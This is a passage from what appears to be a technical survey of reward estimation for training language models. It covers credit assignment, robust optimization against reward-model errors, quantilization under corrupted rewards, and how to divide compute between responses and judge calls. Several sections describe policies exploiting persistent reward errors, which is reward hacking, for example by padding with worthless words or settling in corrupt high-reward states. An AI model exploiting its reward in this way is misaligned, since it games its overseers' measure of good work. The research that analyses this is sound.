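| Exact contribution | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Estimated contribution | 1.90 | 15.4 |
| Version without the risky division | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The exact and estimated contributions use the same baseline, so the difference between them comes from estimation noise. This noise grew as the router became more confident and picked some agents very rarely. The third signal no longer estimates the contribution correctly, but it still gives the correct average gradient and is less noisy than the shared reward. Under GRPO's normalization, it lost this advantage, and its updates were 1.92 times as large as the shared reward's by the same measure.

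Less noise didn't always improve training. With three agents and seven seeds, none of the signals was clearly better than the others. Ben-Gal and Tong then ran a preregistered test with nine agents and a router that picked at random, which keeps p at 1/9. Agents trained on their estimated contributions beat those trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At twice the original learning rate, none of their 10 runs collapsed, compared with 4 of 10 under the shared reward. By analogy, dividing a reward should help most when a response has many parts that each add noise to the others' updates.

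### Monte Carlo continuations

Another way to assign credit is to estimate how much each step changes the expected reward. VinePPO samples K new continuations from the current policy after each step of a response and averages their rewards. A step's credit is the average after it minus the average before it. If 3 of 9 continuations sampled before a step succeed and 6 of 9 sampled after it succeed, the step's credit is +0.33.

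The averages depend only on the text so far and on fresh continuations, so this method avoids the bias in SCAR and the gradient is unbiased for any K. Errors in the credits also cancel, as they do with a sampled order. If the trainer overestimates the chance of success at some point, the credit for the step before it rises and the credit for the step after it falls by the same amount.

With a success probability of 0.5 and nine continuations, the standard deviation is 0.17 for each average and 0.24 for the difference between two averages. With one continuation, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.71. For most steps, then, the noise is much larger than the true credit. Even so, Kazemnejad and colleagues found that training a 1.1-billion-parameter model worked with one continuation, and that accuracy rose with three and nine. Each update took longer with more continuations, but the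 model reached a given accuracy in less total time.

The usual alternative in PPO is a value network, which predicts the expected reward from the text so far. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared a value network and the average of nine continuations with a reference value, the average of 256 continuations. The value network came within 0.05 of the reference at most 65% of the time, while the average of nine did so 70% to 90% of the time. When the reference is 0.5, an average of nine can't come that close, because its nearest possible values are 0.44 and 0.56. The high accuracy must therefore come largely from points where success or failure was already nearly certain. When used to choose the best of five possible next steps, the value network did little better than chance for most of training, while the continuations usually gave the correct choice.

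With K = 9 continuations per step, a ten-step solution needs about 90 extra continuations. Each VinePPO update took up to twice as long as a PPO update for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a smaller model. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in two-thirds of the time for the larger model and one-third of the time for the smaller one. This shows that noisy, unbiased credit can train a model better than a smoother estimate with persistent errors, at least for mathematics with an exact checker.

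Later methods try to assign detailed credit with less computation. *SHAPE* (2026) estimates credit for whole segments of reasoning, then adjusts it for each token, giving more weight to tokens where the model was unusually uncertain. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, describes a method called RED that needs no continuations and instead fits a linear regression to the reward model's internal representations to predict how much each token contributes. These predictions have no sampling noise, but any error in the fit persists.

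### Scores for text with gaps

Sampling more orders doesn't correct errors in the reward model's scores, which may be wrong for incomplete text. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained only on full responses may give arbitrary scores to partial ones, because its training doesn't constrain those scores.

In the three-span example, suppose the reward model never saw non-empty text without the answer (A) in training, and so scores such text 0.3 too low. The scores for B, for C, and for B and C together each fall by 0.3, which changes the Shapley values of A, B and C from 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1 to 0.7, 0.2 and −0.2. They still add up to 0.7, so checking the total would not reveal the error.

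*Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025), a research proposal by one of SCAR's authors, criticizes earlier methods because they score partial responses, which fall outside the reward model's training data. It presents SCAR as a solution because SCAR assigns credit within a finished response. But SCAR computes that credit by scoring versions of the response with parts blanked out, which are just as unfamiliar to the reward model. Cao and colleagues list this as a limitation and say that, ideally, text from the current policy would fill the gaps. That is harder than continuing a response from a given point, because the new text has to fit the text on both sides.

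*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) trains a reward model to give partial text the score of its best possible completion. This makes partial scores well defined, but they don't measure what the policy is likely to achieve. A wrong step in a solution would lose no credit if any continuation could correct it, even one the policy was unlikely to write.

Completing the text with continuations sampled from the policy means the reward model scores only complete responses. To measure the effect of scoring incomplete text, a trainer could take a sample of responses, add the spans in the order they appear, and compute each span's credit twice, once leaving the rest blank and once averaging over many continuations. Differences that remain as the number of continuations grows come from scoring incomplete text.

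## What does robust optimization recommend when the reward is uncertain?

Robust optimization recommends the policy that does best in the worst case, across all the reward errors considered plausible. This policy usually stays closer to the reference policy, especially where the reward is doubtful. The ordinary KL penalty already provides robustness to one particular set of errors, but that set doesn't depend on which scores are unreliable. More targeted rules have brought modest gains in language-model experiments, though they don't protect against errors their designers failed to include.

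### The max-min problem

Let r̄(y) be the expected computed reward and d(y) its persistent error, so that the true reward is r̄(y) − d(y). The trainer doesn't know d but can specify an *uncertainty set* D of errors that seem possible. The robust policy solves

max over π of [ min over d in D of E[r̄(y) − d(y)] ]

where y is a response written by π. This is like a game in which the trainer picks a policy and an adversary, who knows the policy, picks the error that hurts it most.

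Resampled noise doesn't belong in the uncertainty set. It averages to zero for each response, so a policy can't keep benefiting from it as it can from a persistent error. Guarding against this noise can even favor a worse response. Suppose a judge's scores average 8 with a standard deviation of 2 for one response, and 7 with a standard deviation of 0.2 for another. If the trainer takes the lowest of four scores, the first response gets about 5.9 on average and the second gets 6.8. Noise in a stored score does belong in the set if the trainer reuses that score, because the error then persists.

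The max-min rule also differs from taking the lowest score for each response. Suppose one reward model scores response A at 1 and B at 3, and another scores A at 3 and B at 1. A policy that writes each response half the time averages 2 under either model, so its worst case is 2. Taking the lowest score for each response gives the same policy an average of 1, because it uses the first model's score for A and the second model's score for B.

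### An ellipsoid of possible errors

Suppose the trainer has an estimate of how large the errors are and how they vary together, in the form of a covariance matrix V with a row and column for each response. A natural uncertainty set is the ellipsoid of errors with

dᵀ V⁻¹ d ≤ κ²

where κ sets its size. To find the worst error for a policy π, write d = V^(1/2) u, where u is a vector of length at most κ. The loss is then πᵀd = (V^(1/2) π)ᵀ u. This is largest when u points in the same direction as V^(1/2) π, which makes the worst-case reward

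πᵀ r̄ − κ · √(πᵀ V π)

The square root is the standard deviation of the policy's expected reward, given the uncertainty about d. So the rule is to maximize the mean minus κ standard deviations.

For example, suppose response A has an estimated reward of 0.8 with an error standard deviation of 0.4, and response B has an estimated reward of 0.6 with an error standard deviation of 0.1. If the errors are independent and κ = 1, the worst-case reward is 0.4 for always writing A and 0.5 for always writing B. The best policy writes A 19% of the time and has a worst case of 0.527, which is higher because independent errors partly average out. If the errors are perfectly correlated, they don't average out, and the best policy always writes B. The rule is then the same as subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from each response's score.

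The simplest ellipsoid is a ball, which treats the errors of all responses as independent and equally large. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) proves that a ball of radius α is equivalent to a penalty of α · √(Σ π(y)²). This penalty is smallest when the policy gives every possible response the same probability, which for a language model means writing random strings of tokens.

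*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) avoids this by replacing π with π − π₀ in the formula, which makes the penalty zero at the reference policy. No one can write out V for all possible responses, but an ensemble of reward models gives a rough estimate of the penalty. If five reward models estimate a policy's gain over the reference policy as 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, the mean gain is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.29. With κ = 2, the worst-case gain is about 0.42.

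### The adversary behind the KL penalty

Now suppose the uncertainty set contains every error f that satisfies

E₀[exp(f(y)/β)] ≤ 1

where E₀ is the average over responses written by the reference policy π₀. The max-min problem for this set is exactly the ordinary KL-penalized objective.

The proof uses a variational formula for the KL divergence. For any function g of the response, define a policy π_g(y) = π₀(y) · exp(g(y)) / E₀[exp(g)]. Taking the logarithm of π_g/π₀ and averaging over π gives

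KL(π ‖ π₀) − KL(π ‖ π_g) = E[g] − log E₀[exp(g)]

where E is the average over π. Since KL(π ‖ π_g) can't be negative, the right-hand side is at most KL(π ‖ π₀), and it reaches that value when g = log(π/π₀). Now set g = f/β. For every error in the set, log E₀[exp(f/β)] is at most zero, and so

E[f] ≤ β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The error f = β · log(π/π₀) is in the set and reaches this limit, so the worst-case reward is E[r̄] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

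In the worst case, the computed reward is too high for responses that training has made more common and too low for those it has made rarer. In the earlier example, responses A and B have computed rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and the reference policy writes them equally often. With β = 0.04, the best policy writes A 92% of the time. The worst error for this policy overstates A's reward by 0.025 and understates B's by 0.075. Both true rewards are then 0.575, so changing how often the policy writes each response would not raise its average true reward.

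A larger weight β strengthens the adversary by enlarging the set of reward errors it can choose from. If a kind of response makes up a share q of the reference policy's output, no error in the set can overstate the reward of that whole kind by more than β · ln(1/q). With β = 0.04, the limit is 0.28 for a kind that makes up one response in a thousand and 0.03 for one that makes up half.

A real error d may lie outside the set, but subtracting the constant c = β · log E₀[exp(d/β)] from it brings it inside. The true reward is therefore at least the penalized objective minus c. In the earlier Gaussian model, c is τ²/(2β), so the guaranteed true gain is s²/(2β), half of the actual gain of s²/β. With heavy-tailed error, c is infinite, so this argument gives no finite lower bound on the true reward.

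A policy can meet a valid guarantee and still do worse than the reference policy. If the scorer overrates B by 0.2, the policy writes B 92% of the time. The formula guarantees a true reward of at least 0.503, and the policy gets 0.508, but the reference policy got 0.55.

The KL penalty also doesn't account for how reliable each score is. If the reference policy writes two responses equally often, both get the same protection, even if an exact checker scored one and an unreliable judge scored the other. Hahami and colleagues address this with a second adversary, which shifts weight towards the reward models with the lowest scores, subject to a penalty of b times the KL divergence from the original weights. The variational formula then gives −b · log(average of exp(−score/b)), the rule described earlier for combining an ensemble's scores. Training uses this as the reward in the usual KL-penalized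 objective.

### How the theoretical results differ

*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves the most general version. For any convex penalty, the policy that is best with the penalty is also optimal without it for some worst-case reward. The adversary who chooses that reward is itself penalized for departing from the original one. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows that when the policy's penalty is KL, the adversary's penalty becomes the explicit limit on f above. It also derives the worst error and extends the analysis to other divergences.

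*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) studies an entropy bonus, which rewards varied behaviour without a reference policy, and concludes that the resulting policy isn't robust with respect to the reward it was trained on. Brekelmans and colleagues trace such conclusions to a missing constant. With N possible responses, the entropy bonus equals β · log N minus a KL penalty towards the uniform policy. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best, but it changes the set of reward errors f that the policy is robust to, which must now satisfy Σ exp(f/β) ≤ 1. An error of zero gives a sum of N, so this set excludes the original reward, whereas the set for the KL penalty includes it.

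Derman and colleagues work in the other direction, starting with a set of possible reward errors and deriving the penalty from it. They can recover the KL penalty, but only with a set that changes with the policy and has a different shape from the one Brekelmans and colleagues found. The same penalty can therefore correspond to different sets of errors.

These results are useful in practice because computing a penalty can be much faster than solving the worst-case problem directly. In a five-by-five grid world with uncertain rewards and dynamics, Derman and colleagues took 54.8 seconds to evaluate a policy the direct way and 0.02 seconds with the equivalent penalty. A penalty doesn't always save time, however. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that an entropy bonus can solve any robust-reward problem if the trainer uses the right substitute reward, but finding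 that reward requires solving the robust problem first.

### When any reward could be wrong

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows that some assumption about the error is unavoidable. In its model, an agent moves between states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1 and an observed reward that may be corrupt. For any true reward function r and any corruption of it, there is another possible world in which the true reward is 1 − r and a different corruption produces the same observations. A policy that averages 0.9 in the first world averages 0.1 in the second, and the agent cannot tell the two worlds apart however much it observes. Every policy's worst-case *regret*, its shortfall from the best policy, is therefore at least half that of the worst possible policy.

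An agent can do badly even when few states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues construct cases with at most two corrupt states, where high rewards are common and the agent can reach and stay in any state. An agent that seeks the highest observed reward can still settle in a corrupt state with almost no true reward. A Bayesian agent that tries to infer the true reward can do the same, because it has no evidence about which states are corrupt.

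One way to handle corrupt rewards is to let the agent learn about each state's reward from several sources. If at most q sources are corrupt and more than 2q provide information about a state, the majority must be right. For example, three sources are enough if at most one is corrupt. For language models, the sources could be different judges, but the majority is no longer guaranteed to be right if a shared error affects most of them.

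The other escape is *quantilization*, which means choosing at random among all states with an observed reward above some threshold. If a share c of the states is corrupt and high rewards are common, the best threshold keeps the average regret per step to at most

1 − (1 − √c)²

This is about 0.06 if 0.1% of states are corrupt, but 0.53 if 10% are. A language-model version might sample from the highest-scoring tenth of the reference policy's responses. No kind of response could then become more than ten times as common, so a flaw in 0.1% of the reference policy's responses could appear in at most 1% of the new policy's.

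Other ways of randomizing don't give the same protection. Everitt and colleagues describe a case where one action leads to an honest state with a reward just below 1, and many actions lead to a single corrupt state whose observed reward is 1 but whose true reward is 0. A softmax policy, which weights actions by the exponential of their estimated value, nearly always ends up in the corrupt state because so many actions lead there. Quantilizing over states picks the honest one half the time. A KL-penalized language model also weights individual responses exponentially, so it has the same weakness when thousands of wordings share one flaw. To get the benefit of quantilizing over states, a trainer would have to group responses that are likely to be wrong for the same reason.

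### Reward-robust training of language models

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a reward model that had five output heads. Each head gives a mean score and a standard deviation, and the mean from the most confident head serves as the *nominal* reward. The training objective is

λ · nominal objective + (1 − λ) · worst-case objective

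Yan and colleagues argue against optimizing only for the worst case, because it tends to produce mediocre performance everywhere and depends heavily on an accurate uncertainty set. After 800 steps, average benchmark accuracy was 2.42% higher with λ = 0.4 than with the nominal reward alone, and 2.03% higher with λ = 0.6. After 200 steps, the gains were 0.99% and 1.40%, respectively. On some tasks, including grade-school mathematics, the model trained on the nominal reward got worse between steps 200 and 800.

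The growing advantage suggests that the worst-case term limited damage from longer training. But a stronger KL penalty or earlier stopping might have done the same, and comparing the method with these alternatives would show how much the five heads contribute. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so they don't directly show whether the policy exploited the reward model less.

In another test, Yan and colleagues replaced the score from each of the five heads with a random draw from a standard Gaussian. Over 200 steps, performance fell most when the reward was a single draw, less when it was the minimum of the five and least when it was constant. They count this in favour of the minimum, but a simpler explanation is that the minimum varies less than a single draw, with a standard deviation of 0.67 instead of 1. The test is therefore about reducing noise, and the mean of the five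 would do that better, with a standard deviation of 0.45.

### Variance-aware fine-tuning

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, found that reward models often disagree with one another, and they linked this variability to the risk of making a policy worse. The 2025 follow-up by Banerjee and colleagues trains policies to maximize the average of

reward − σ²(y) · log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x))

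where σ²(y) is the estimated variance of the response's reward, in this case from persistent differences between reward models as well as from noise. Ordinary training in their comparison uses a weight of 1 for every response.

One experiment compared 80 GPT-2 policies trained the ordinary way with 80 given variance-aware training. Ten reward models with 2 billion parameters each were used to estimate the reward and its variance, and a separate, larger reward model stood in for the true reward. Variance-aware training reduced the share of policies that scored below the reference policy from 29% to 5%. It did not clearly change the average true reward, which was 0.31 with ordinary training and 0.34 with variance-aware training, a difference well within chance.

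The paper's other experiments trained Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model, and risk fell there too, in one case from 36% to 7%. In these experiments, a judge gave each response an interval of scores, training used a random draw from the interval, and the midpoint counted as the true reward. This design makes the noise average to zero, so the experiments don't test persistent error.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from knowing where the reward is uncertain. If a response's reward interval is 20 points wide, its variance is 33, so the variance-aware penalty is 33 times the ordinary one. A stronger penalty of any kind would tend to keep policies closer together. Running ordinary training with the same average penalty would separate the two effects.

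As a side effect, the weighted penalty also moves the policy away from uncertain responses, even if that means leaving the reference policy. Suppose two responses have equal rewards and the reference policy writes them equally often, but their variances are 10 and 1. The objective is highest when the policy writes the more uncertain response only about 21% of the time. Banerjee and colleagues give a closed form for the best policy, proportional to π₀ · exp(reward/(βσ²)), but it can't be right when variances differ, because adding 10 to every reward would change the policy it gives but not which policy is best.

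### Worst-case regret and other recent proposals

*Distributionally robust* methods guard against a set of probability distributions instead of a set of fixed errors. These distributions might be over prompts, preferences or possible reward functions. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) applies this approach to online training, where the policy keeps generating new responses.

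*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) replaces worst-case reward with worst-case regret as the objective. Suppose response B is certainly worth 0.5, while A is worth either 0.4 or 1. The max-min reward policy always chooses B, which guarantees 0.5 but gives up 0.5 if A is worth 1. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret chooses A 83% of the time, and its regret is about 0.08 in either case. Minimizing regret is attractive when the max-min policy would give up a large possible gain to avoid a small loss. It is riskier when the policy must never fall below some standard.

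*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) focuses on the sign of the advantage. This is a reasonable target because if an error changes only the size of an advantage, the update still moves the response's probability in the right direction.

### How large should the set be?

An uncertainty set that is too large lowers the reward even when the estimates are accurate. In the ellipsoid example with independent errors, the policy always writes A if κ is 0.5 or less, but writes it only 19% of the time at κ = 1. If the estimated rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 are correct, raising κ from 0.5 to 1 lowers the average reward from 0.80 to 0.64. For the KL penalty in the Gaussian model, doubling β halves the true gain.

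Containing all the reward errors with high probability can require a very large uncertainty set. With independent Gaussian errors on 1,000 responses, an ellipsoid needs κ ≈ 33 to contain the whole error vector with 95% probability. For a single policy chosen before anyone sees the scores, κ = 1.64 gives a lower bound that holds 95% of the time. The penalty in the guarantee that Banerjee and colleagues derive also grows with the square root of the number of prompt–response pairs. Their theorem inverts the exponent in the probability, but the proof has it correct. Modeling errors by type allows a much smaller set. If all the error comes from five independent biases, such as overrating length or confidence, κ ≈ 3.3 is enough.

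A large uncertainty set can still exclude the real error. In the earlier example of five reward models that all overrate length, the bonus for 800 worthless words averages 8 points across the models, with a standard deviation of about 0.6. Cancelling the bonus would take κ ≈ 13, which would also suppress good responses on which the models disagree. Everitt and colleagues similarly reject the assumption that every error is small, because in their examples of corruption the observed reward is high while the true reward is close to zero.

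A trainer can calibrate the set by comparing computed and trusted scores on responses from both the reference policy and the current one. If five reward models predict a gain of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the trusted scores show a gain of 0.3, κ must be at least about 2.3 for the set to include the actual error of 0.7. With 400 responses from each policy and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of this comparison is about 0.07. The trainer must repeat the check during training because the policy may find new errors as it moves away from the reference policy.

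Calibrating β from the condition on exp(f/β) is much harder. At β = 0.04, an error of 1 point has a weight of exp(25), or about 70 billion, so one rare response that the sample missed could dominate the average. Training with several values of β and keeping the policy with the highest trusted score is more reliable. A more elaborate robust method should therefore have to beat an ordinary KL penalty tuned on the same trusted scores.

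## How should compute be divided between responses and reward evaluations?

For a judge with ordinary noise, the best number of calls per response is usually between one and four, and finding the exact optimum saves little compute. A formula gives the optimum from the judge's noise, the differences between responses, and the compute needed for each response and each judge call. Near the optimum, extra compute helps more when used for additional responses or a better judge than for more calls per response.

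### The square-root rule

Suppose an update uses n responses in total, across all its prompts, and the trainer scores each one m times. The variance of the gradient is then roughly proportional to (s² + σ²/m)/n, as shown earlier. If each response costs c_g to generate and train on, and each judge call costs c_j, the total cost is

C = n · (c_g + m · c_j)

Solving for n and substituting shows that the variance is proportional to

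(s² + σ²/m) · (c_g + m · c_j) / C

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on m, which are m · s² · c_j and σ² · c_g / m. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. This gives

m* = (σ/s) · √(c_g/c_j)

The budget C doesn't appear in this formula, so a trainer with ten times the compute should generate ten times as many responses and score each one the same number of times as before.

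If the noise variance equals the variance of the true rewards and a response takes four times as much compute as a judge call, then m* = 2. With s² = σ² = 1, c_g = 4 and c_j = 1, the product of the two brackets is 2 × 5 = 10 with one call, 1.5 × 6 = 9 with two and 1.25 × 8 = 10 with four. The second call saves only 10% of the compute needed for a given variance, and four calls are no better than one. If a response and a call take the same compute, m* = 1, and a second call raises the product from 4 to 4.5.

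Since m must be a whole number, it helps to know when one more call pays for itself. Going from m calls to m + 1 is worthwhile if

(σ²/s²) · (c_g/c_j) > m(m + 1)

The left side must exceed 2 to justify a second call, 6 for a third and 12 for a fourth. The table gives the best whole number of calls and the compute it saves compared with one call.

| Noise variance ÷ reward variance | Response costs the same as a call | 4 times as much | 16 times as much |
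|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 1 call | 2 calls, 4% | 3 calls, 18% |
| 1 | 1 call | 2 calls, 10% | 4 calls, 26% |
| 4 | 2 calls, 10% | 4 calls, 36% | 8 calls, 58% |

The first row matches the median prompt in Patel and colleagues' measurements, which had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1.5. Repeated scoring saves a lot of compute only when the judge is very noisy or uses far less compute than generation.

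A trainer can also check a running system without computing m*. At the optimum, the share of the variance that comes from judge noise equals the share of the compute used for judging. In the example with two calls, both shares are one third. If the variance share is larger than the compute share, the trainer should add judge calls, and if it is smaller, the trainer should add responses. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives the same optimality condition for splitting an evaluation budget between cheap judge scores and expensive trusted labels.

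### Measuring the two costs

The compute per response, c_g, should include everything that one more response adds, including training on it. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compares ordinary GRPO with a version that uses rewards estimated from sampled continuations, once at equal numbers of tokens and once at equal training time. A continuation token takes less time than a token in a response that the model also trains on, because continuations run in large batches and need no gradient. Counting the budget in tokens therefore overstates how much compute reward estimation takes.

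The compute needed to generate a response, relative to that needed to evaluate it, varies a great deal between tasks. Long reasoning makes responses take more compute, and *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generation can take 70% of the computational resources when responses may run to 16,000 tokens. The compute needed for evaluation varies even more. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues) reports that a reward model's score takes about as much compute as generating one token, whereas a judge that reasons first often writes more than 1,000. For short answers, such a judge can use more compute than generating the response did, and m* can then fall below 1.

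*PAIR* (2026), which studies rewards for agents that take many steps, estimates that about 770,000 judge calls would take 107 GPU-hours, or half a GPU-second each. A complete attempt at one of its tasks takes 5 to 25 seconds. One call per attempt would therefore add a tenth of the generation time or less, but a call for each of ten steps would add 5 seconds, as long as a short attempt. Calls add up in the same way for sampled attributions. If m counts sampled orders, c_j is the compute used by all the calls in one order, so m* is usually 1.

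Judging can also overlap with other work. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, timed two runs that differed only in the judge. A judge with 8 billion parameters used 25.0 hours of cumulative judging time, and a smaller one used 2.3 hours. But the calls ran in parallel, so the whole run took 11.2 hours with the large judge and 8.9 with the small one. A trainer who cares about elapsed time should count the large judge as adding 2.3 hours, while one who pays for every GPU-hour should count nearly 23 extra judging hours.

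### When the rule needs adjusting

The derivation assumes that the update is linear in the scores, that the noise is independent between calls, and that the length of a response's gradient is unrelated to its reward. It also ignores the variance added by estimating the baseline from the group. When the baseline comes from the other responses, a group of n has about the variance of n − 1 responses with a perfect baseline. Suppose each prompt gets 30 units of compute and, as in the example, a response takes 4 units and a call takes 1. The trainer can then use six responses with one call each or five with two calls each. The variances are 2/5 = 0.4 and 1.5/4 = 0.375, so the second call reduces variance by 6%, compared with 10% under a perfect baseline. Small groups therefore shift the best split towards more responses and fewer calls per response.

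A minimum group size can have the same effect. If a prompt is so hard that the policy solves it once in 30 attempts, eight responses will usually all be wrong, and scoring them more often won't help. The variance formula doesn't include the value of finding a rare good response. If memory limits the number of responses per update, spare compute can go to extra calls even beyond m*, though more updates may be a better use of it.

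GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation leaves the rule unchanged for a single prompt with a large group, but it magnifies the noise on prompts whose responses are nearly equal. The rule would then assign more calls to those prompts, since m* grows without limit as s shrinks. But the model can learn almost nothing from them, so dropping the division or skipping the prompts takes less compute than making the extra calls.

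Persistent error that is independent of the true reward lowers m*, because the variance of the judge's expected scores, s² + τ², replaces s² in the rule. If s² = σ² = τ² = 1 and a response takes four times as much compute as a judge call, m* falls from 2 to 1.4, and one or two calls do equally well. The pilot measurements described earlier estimate s² + τ², so a trainer can use them in the formula without adjustment.

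### A small judge or a large one

Instead of calling the same judge again, a trainer can pay for a more accurate one. Timor and colleagues analyse this choice for a fixed budget B that covers only the scoring. If scoring one response costs c and leaves noise of variance σ²(c), the budget covers B/c responses. The variance that noise adds to the gradient is then at most a constant times

Φ(c) = c · σ²(c)

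divided by B. The best level of accuracy is therefore the one that minimizes cost times noise variance.

The best split depends on how quickly noise falls as compute per evaluation, c, increases. Suppose σ²(c) = A · c^(−p), so that Φ(c) = A · c^(1−p). If p = 2, doubling c cuts the noise variance to a quarter and halves Φ, so the trainer should use the most accurate scores available. If p = 0.5, doubling c reduces the variance by only 29% and raises Φ by 41%, so the scores that take the least compute are best. If p = 1, the choice makes no difference. Averaging m calls to one judge is an example of this last case, because it takes m times as much compute and divides the variance by m.

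Timor and colleagues work out two other cases. If the noise falls linearly to zero at some maximum amount of compute per score, using either the minimum or the maximum is optimal, and anything in between is worse. If some noise remains however much compute each score gets, the minimum is again best, because averaging over more responses removes noise that more compute per score can't.

This result leaves out the cost of generating responses, which is why it can recommend buying nearly worthless scores for an enormous number of them. Including that cost doesn't make Φ useless, though. At m*, the product of variance and cost equals

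(s · √c_g + σ · √c_j)²

This expression depends on the judge only through σ²c_j, its noise variance times the compute each call uses. So if the trainer can choose the number of calls freely, the judge with the lower Φ is still the better choice.

For example, let s² = 1 and c_g = 20. A small judge uses 1 unit of compute per call and has a noise variance of 2, while a large judge uses 10 units and has a noise variance of 0.25. With one call each, the large judge gives a much lower product of variance and compute, at 1.25 × 30 = 37.5 against 3 × 21 = 63. Six calls to the small judge lower its product to 1.33 × 26 ≈ 34.7, which is better than the large judge's and consistent with the small judge's lower Φ (2 against 2.5). Comparing Φ can pick the wrong judge when m* is below 1 for one of them, because each response needs at least one full call.

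*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for estimating the scores of a fixed set of responses. The best plan uses only one judge for each response, the one with the lowest product of cost and variance. That judge can differ between responses, since a small specialist's scores may vary little on one topic and widely on another. The proof assumes that every judge's expected score equals the true one. Without that assumption, the rule could select a cheap judge whose scores are consistently wrong.

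Experiments by Xie and colleagues show how much persistent error can matter. Their small judge is a *probe*, a linear classifier that takes a frozen language model's internal representation as input and estimates the probability that a response meets one criterion. It has essentially no resampled noise, so repeated calls are pointless. Xie and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy on science questions with five different judges.

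| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o's labels (macro-F1) | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe, 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe, 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe, 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Written verdict, 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The untrained policy scored 0.232. The 1.7-billion-parameter probe took about a tenth as much judging time as the written verdicts and produced a better policy. The two larger probes agreed more closely with the reference labels but produced worse policies. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave too many responses nearly the same extreme score, so GRPO had few differences in score to compare.

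The probes' advantage over written verdicts may partly reflect GPT-4o's own errors, because GPT-4o both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final policies. A policy trained with the probes could score well by matching GPT-4o's mistakes, whereas the judge that wrote verdicts was not trained on GPT-4o's labels. People preferred the best probe's policy to the untrained one in 72 of 100 comparisons, but they did not compare it with the policy trained on written verdicts.

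### Prompts, responses and update steps

The number n in the rule counts all the responses in an update, so the trainer still has to decide how many prompts to spread them over and how many updates to run. Cheng and colleagues studied this in experiments that used about 120,000 hours on H200 GPUs. They measured the budget as

total responses = prompts per update × responses per prompt × updates

The best number of responses per prompt rose with the compute budget along an S-shaped curve. With 32 prompts per update and problems that the starting model solved 30% to 60% of the time, 512 responses per prompt gave the best results at the largest budgets. On problems it solved at most about 6% of the time, the curve levelled off earlier, and groups of 512 did worse than smaller ones. Cheng and colleagues argue that very large groups waste compute on problems the model can't yet solve, when more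 updates on the solvable ones would help.

The number of prompts per update mattered less than the group size. On the easier problems, validation reward varied by 9.2% across group sizes and by 1.9% across numbers of prompts. On the hard problems, it varied by 3.1% and 2.2%. They advise choosing the group size from the total compute budget, using the fewest prompts that keep training stable, and using the rest of the budget for more updates. If hardware fixes the number of responses per update, a short run should favour more prompts, and a long run on easier problems should favour larger groups.

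The best group size also depends on the size of the training set. With 6,000 problems, performance kept improving up to groups of 512, but with 500 problems, performance peaked at groups of 256, and larger groups led to overfitting.

Gradient variance alone doesn't explain these results. In a bandit where each problem has its own parameters, theory favours making more updates rather than using larger groups. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to *interference*, where an update that improves the model on one problem makes it worse on another. At equal compute, groups of 128 improved performance more evenly across problems than groups of 8, and the smaller groups left more problems unsolved.

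Their rewards were exact and took almost no compute to evaluate, so the optimal group sizes might change with a noisy judge. By the variance formula, 16 responses with one call each and σ² = s² give about the same variance as 8 responses with exact scores. But 16 responses still give 16 chances to find a rare solution, which is another reason to prefer more responses to repeated calls on hard problems.

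Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. If every response costs the same, their bound is smallest with a single response per prompt. If processing a new prompt costs c_prefill and writing a response costs c_decode, the best number is

max{1, (c_prefill/c_decode)^(2/3)}

A prompt that contains a long document and costs eight times as much as a response would justify four responses. A refinement uses the variance of rewards within a prompt, σ²_rollout, and between prompts' average rewards, σ²_prompt. The best number is then about

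√( (c_prefill/c_decode) · (σ²_rollout/σ²_prompt) )

or 1 if that is larger. This has the same form as the rule for m*, because both concern a sample taken in two stages, where the first stage has its own cost and variance.

Tang and colleagues' result doesn't conflict with Cheng and colleagues' because the two measure different things. Tang and colleagues bound the error in estimating a policy's average objective, and for that purpose a new prompt is usually more informative than another answer to an old one. But GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt with only one answer. Tang and colleagues' formulas are therefore useful for planning an evaluation set but shouldn't determine the group size in training.

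### Extra calls for uncertain cases

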